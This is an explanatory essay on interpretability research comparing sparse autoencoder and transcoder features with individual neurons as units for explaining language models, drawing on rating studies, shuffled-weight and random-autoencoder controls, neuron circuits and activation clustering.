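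Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model examples that activate a feature, had the model write similar text, and measured sensitivity as how often the feature fired on the new text. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Among dictionaries of the same size, sensitivity was higher when more features could be active at once. Of 1,347 features that were easy to describe, 82 fired on half or less of the matching text, so a clear description is not enough to establish sensitivity.

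### "The Korean feature" and "the citation feature"

These results suggest that the four-context neuron may not break down into exactly four features. Korean might have one feature in a small dictionary and several in a larger one. The model has separate features for the first and second parts of split Tamil characters, and it could have similar features for Korean if the tokenizer splits Korean characters.

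Geometry also limits what one feature can do. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs. A ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations, so it can match "Korean" exactly only if some flat boundary separates all the Korean tokens from everything else. If none does, training the autoencoder longer won't produce an exact match. Several features firing together may still mark out the right region, but even this doesn't work for every concept.

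Citations are probably split among more features. One feature that Bricken and colleagues found, A/1/3949, fires on "pone" and occasionally on "pgen" and "pcbi", which are abbreviations for PLOS journals. They appear in citation keys such as "@pone.0082392", and the feature predicts the full stop that follows them. It fires on 0.02% of tokens. It is highly reproducible, since its best match in model B has a correlation of 0.98, and it is monosemantic over most of its activity. But it covers only a tiny part of academic citations. Authors' names, years and page numbers could each have their own features, some of which might also fire outside citations.

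The number of features behind the neuron's response to "citations" depends partly on the dictionary's size and partly on what people count as a citation. We don't know whether feature A/1/3949 contributes to this neuron.

### What would complete the case for this neuron

The first step would be to rank the features by how much they contribute to the neuron, using tokens sampled from its whole activation range. The ranking should include features that fit none of the four contexts.

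Each important feature would then go through the five tests. A score based on Unicode blocks would work for Korean, and one based on the fixed format of request headers might work for HTTP. The method of Tian and colleagues is more promising for citations and dialogue because it needs no formal definition of the context. Features that cover parts of the same context should be tested together as well as separately, because a harmless split will look like a failure of sensitivity if they are only tested separately.

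Finally, someone would have to measure how much of the neuron's activity remains unexplained. A natural measure is

unexplained share = Σ(xₙ − x̂ₙ)² / Σ(xₙ − x̄ₙ)²

where xₙ is the neuron's activation on a token, x̂ₙ is the rebuilt value and x̄ₙ is the neuron's average activation. A share of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a share of 1 means that the dictionary does no better than always guessing the average. It would make sense to calculate this separately for each context, since a good result on citations could hide a poor one on Korean.

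It also matters which features contribute to x̂ₙ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron outputs 3 on a Korean token. The baseline supplies 0.4, Korean features that passed the tests supply 1.7, and a feature nobody can describe supplies 0.5. The dictionary rebuilds 2.6 of the 3, but only 2.1 comes from the baseline and features that a person understands. Reporting both figures would separate reconstruction error from gaps in interpretation. Setting the neuron's activation to each value in turn, while leaving the other 511 neurons alone, would show how much the missing parts affect the model's predictions.

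## Are features better units than neurons?

If features are the better units, people should find it easier to say what a typical feature does than what a typical neuron does. Bricken and colleagues tested this on the features of A/1 and the 512 neurons of the same layer.

### The 2023 ratings

Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rubric described earlier allows at most 14 points, including 3 for how well the interpretation fits the tokens that the feature or neuron promotes. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features.

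A score of 0 means that Jermyn could not guess what the neuron might represent. The four-context neuron may be easier to interpret than most others in the layer, because someone could list what it responds to.

The scores come from a single rater, and the blinding was probably imperfect. Neurons fire on more text, and more varied text, than features do, so someone who knew the layer well could often have guessed which was which. But this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points out of 14.

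To evaluate more features and neurons, Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude 2. Claude read up to 49 examples of a feature's or neuron's activity and wrote a short explanation. In a new conversation, it used the explanation to predict activations on about 540 other tokens. The predictions were clearly better for features than for neurons.

That result depends on the choice of tokens, because Bricken and colleagues deliberately included many on which the feature or neuron fired. When they reweighted the tokens to match ordinary text, many of the features' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Features fire so rarely that nearly all the weight then goes to tokens where they don't fire, and wrongly predicting that a feature fires on a few of those tokens is enough to lower its score sharply.

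Claude also used its explanations to predict which next tokens a feature or neuron promotes. Half of the candidates came from just below the top ten by logit weight, and the other half were random. Accuracy averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. The median neuron scored 53%. The test was easier because Claude had seen the top ten tokens when it wrote each explanation, but this was true for both features and neurons.

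Neel Nanda's replication found many interpretable features in another one-layer model, including one that fired on words in title case. About 92% of the features were spread over many neurons, so the autoencoder was mostly not just picking out the most interpretable neurons. The neurons weren't arbitrary axes, though, because the features' weights on them were more uneven than a random direction's would be.

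### The model with shuffled weights

An autoencoder might pick up patterns in the text itself, even from a model that has learned nothing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

Claude's accuracy on promoted tokens dropped to 50%, as expected with random output weights. Human ratings were also higher for the real model. But when Claude predicted activations from explanations, the median score was higher for the shuffled model's features than for A/1's.

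Bricken and colleagues traced this result to features that fire on a single token, such as "file" or a full stop. These features are trivial to explain, and the explanation predicts almost all of their activations. The shuffled model had more of these features, and they often fired on the same token even at their weakest activations. Among the remaining features, those from A/1 scored higher than those from the shuffled model, which scored about as badly as neurons.

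This explanation is convincing, but it also means that a feature can be easy to predict without reflecting anything the model has learned. The test on promoted tokens is better evidence that a feature reflects learning, because features from a shuffled model can pass it only by luck.

### Autoencoders with random parts

A newer control leaves the language model unchanged and randomises part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mainly used Google's Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained the rest, and in another they fixed the encoder weights instead. A "soft-frozen" version let each feature direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

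In the interpretability test, a language model described each feature and then used the description to judge whether the feature fired on a given passage. Fully trained features scored 0.90 on average and soft-frozen ones 0.88 (0.87 in the abstract). If random directions do almost as well as learned ones, a high score is poor evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own features.

The soft-frozen directions are less random than they sound, though. A direction can consist of 0.8 times its starting vector plus 0.6 times a useful direction at right angles to it. Its cosine similarity with the useful direction is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of around 0.02 in magnitude. The encoder's weights are also unconstrained.

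The stricter versions did much worse on some tests. In one type of autoencoder, the fully trained version explained 85% of the variance in the activations and the soft-frozen version 79%, but versions with completely fixed directions or a completely fixed encoder explained only about 60%. Another test swapped features between prompts to change one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving others alone. The fully trained versions scored about 0.72 to 0.74, while the strictly frozen versions mostly scored around 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features reached an interpretability score of 0.7.

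Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders themselves. That seems right, because the results don't show that trained features are meaningless. The main comparison also doesn't include neurons, so features could still be much better than neurons even if training adds little to some scores.

Their experiment on artificial data is more worrying, because they knew which features the data contained. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 features to learn. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the planted features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each input, recovered 43%. Anthropic's type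 was not among the four, so these percentages may not apply to A/1. But the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well and still miss most of the features.

### Circuits made of neurons

The case for features also assumes that neurons make poor building blocks for explanations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenged this using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for circuits that produce subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". A circuit is a small set of components that can produce a behaviour by itself.

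They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. They then measured

faithfulness = (gap with circuit − gap with all averaged) / (original gap − gap with all averaged)

where the gap is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does the whole job. About 200 neurons, out of some 459,000 in the model, came close to 1, and averaging out those 200 while keeping the rest nearly abolished the behaviour. Circuits made of autoencoder features needed about as many components.

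Earlier comparisons favoured features partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector as "neurons". Switching to the actual neuron activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with features.

Single neurons could also have a large effect on a model's answers. Arora and colleagues studied questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found a neuron whose automatically generated description mentions state capitals. They could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 examples by rescaling this neuron's activation.

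The best reply is that these experiments cover very little text. The agreement benchmark has four sentence templates, and a neuron that helps choose "are" there may do something unrelated in computer code. A small circuit can also be hard to read, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete one still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

A neuron can have many meanings over a whole corpus and still play one clear part in a given task, which may reconcile much of the evidence. Suppose someone studied the four-context neuron using only prompts that end in the middle of a citation. Korean text and HTTP requests would never come up, so the neuron could seem to detect only citations, and changing its activation might affect citations just as expected. These findings would be true of those prompts, but the neuron would be unreliable for detecting citations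 in ordinary text, and switching it off to suppress citations could damage the model's Korean.

The better unit therefore depends partly on the purpose. Neurons have an advantage in explaining a single answer, because they are the model's own components and involve no reconstruction error. But a neuron with four meanings is a bad choice when its label has to hold on any text, even if the neuron appears to have only one meaning in a particular task.

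### Transcoder features that track neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with features more directly. Their features come from transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a layer's activations. Each feature has input and output weights, as a neuron does, so the two are easy to compare. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if both sets of weights closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in most of their analyses.

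In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, neuron features made up between 14% and 59% of all active features in the second half of the layers, and more than half in seven of the transcoders. They were a much smaller part of the dictionaries. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they were 7.2% of the features but 53% of the active ones, because they fire much more often than the others.

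A transcoder has to imitate a layer built from neurons, so copying a frequently active neuron is useful whether or not the neuron has a single meaning. Transcoders often learn a neuron's direction when they could learn others, but this does not show that neurons are good units. For example, one neuron in Gemma 3 4B responds to both "red" and "transparent", and so does the neuron feature that matches it.

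Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that features that don't match a single neuron are less real, because fewer of them reappear when they retrain the transcoder with a different random seed. This holds for one type of transcoder. In another type, with about 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared. Only 13,000 of the features were neuron features, so at least 54,000 of those that reappeared don't match a single neuron.

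Their test of meaning is closer to the 2023 ratings. They gave a language model ten passages that activate one feature and ten that activate another, then had it match a new passage to one of the two, and they repeated the test with neurons. Neurons did about as well as features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the full range. This fits the earlier warning about top examples and suggests that a neuron can be a good unit when it is strongly active, even if it is ambiguous at lower activations.

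Features had a clearer advantage on specific word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature or neuron that best detected the pair and checked whether the example that activated it most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the example contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for features and in none for neurons. But the advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. For two Qwen 3 4B transcoders, the rates were only 21.7% and 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons.

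A classifier that read eight neurons at once could detect the pairs almost perfectly in each layer tested. This is what we would expect from superposition if each pair has its own combination of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron.

### Clustering one neuron's activations

A neuron can also be split without a dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 random neurons from one layer of Gemma 3 4B and collected up to 4,096 strong activations of each. They described each activation by the pattern of activity in the layer's other neurons at that moment, leaving out the eight that fire most often. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the activations into 16 groups with similar patterns.

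To test the groups, a language model was shown ten passages from each of two groups and asked which group another passage belonged to. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Groups based on transcoder features scored between 79% and 94%, so the simple method was among the best. In a harder version, the model saw only what the four neurons most closely associated with each group respond to, and it was still right 76% of the time. A few other neurons are therefore often enough to suggest which meaning is present.

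The invented three-neuron example shows why this can work. Neuron 1 outputs 3 in all four contexts, but neurons 2 and 3 output (4, 0) for Korean, (0, 4) for citations, (0, 0) for dialogue and (6, 6) for HTTP. Sorting tokens by these pairs separates the contexts perfectly.

Clustering would still put a Korean citation in the wrong group, because its pair, (4, 4), is closest to HTTP. The autoencoder also failed on this token, but in a larger layer its Korean and citation features could both be active, whereas clustering assigns each token to a single group. A group also has no direction of its own to subtract from the layer, so its effect on the output is harder to test.

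Still, clustering the four-context neuron's activations, taken from its whole range, by the activity of the other 511 neurons would be a quick first check. The algorithm produces however many groups the researcher asks for, so finding four groups would mean little unless they matched the four kinds of text.

### How far this applies to the one-layer model

Arora and colleagues, like Shabalin and Piotrowski, studied models with gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the other, so its output can be negative, unlike a ReLU neuron's. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat a gated neuron's positive and negative activations as two units. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a model pack in more features while keeping its activity sparse. If so, neurons in the Anthropic model would tend to be messier than those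 in newer models.

In most of the 13 transcoders, neuron features made up a larger share of activity in the second half of the layers than in the first. In Gemma 3 12B, the share rose from 12% to 43%. The one-layer model's only MLP layer is both its first and its last, so neither half's figure clearly applies to it. That layer also has just 512 neurons, compared with 10,240 in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, which probably makes neurons with a single role less common.

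Nanda's replication is a closer comparison, since that model also has one layer and no gating. Only about 4% of its features lay mostly along one neuron. Those few features could still supply much of the activity, since a small share of the Gemma 3 4B transcoder's dictionary supplies half of its activity. Counting activations as well as features in A/1 would show whether the same is true there. If one of the most active features copied the four-context neuron, it would probably respond to the same mixture of text, and the dictionary would not have split the neuron.
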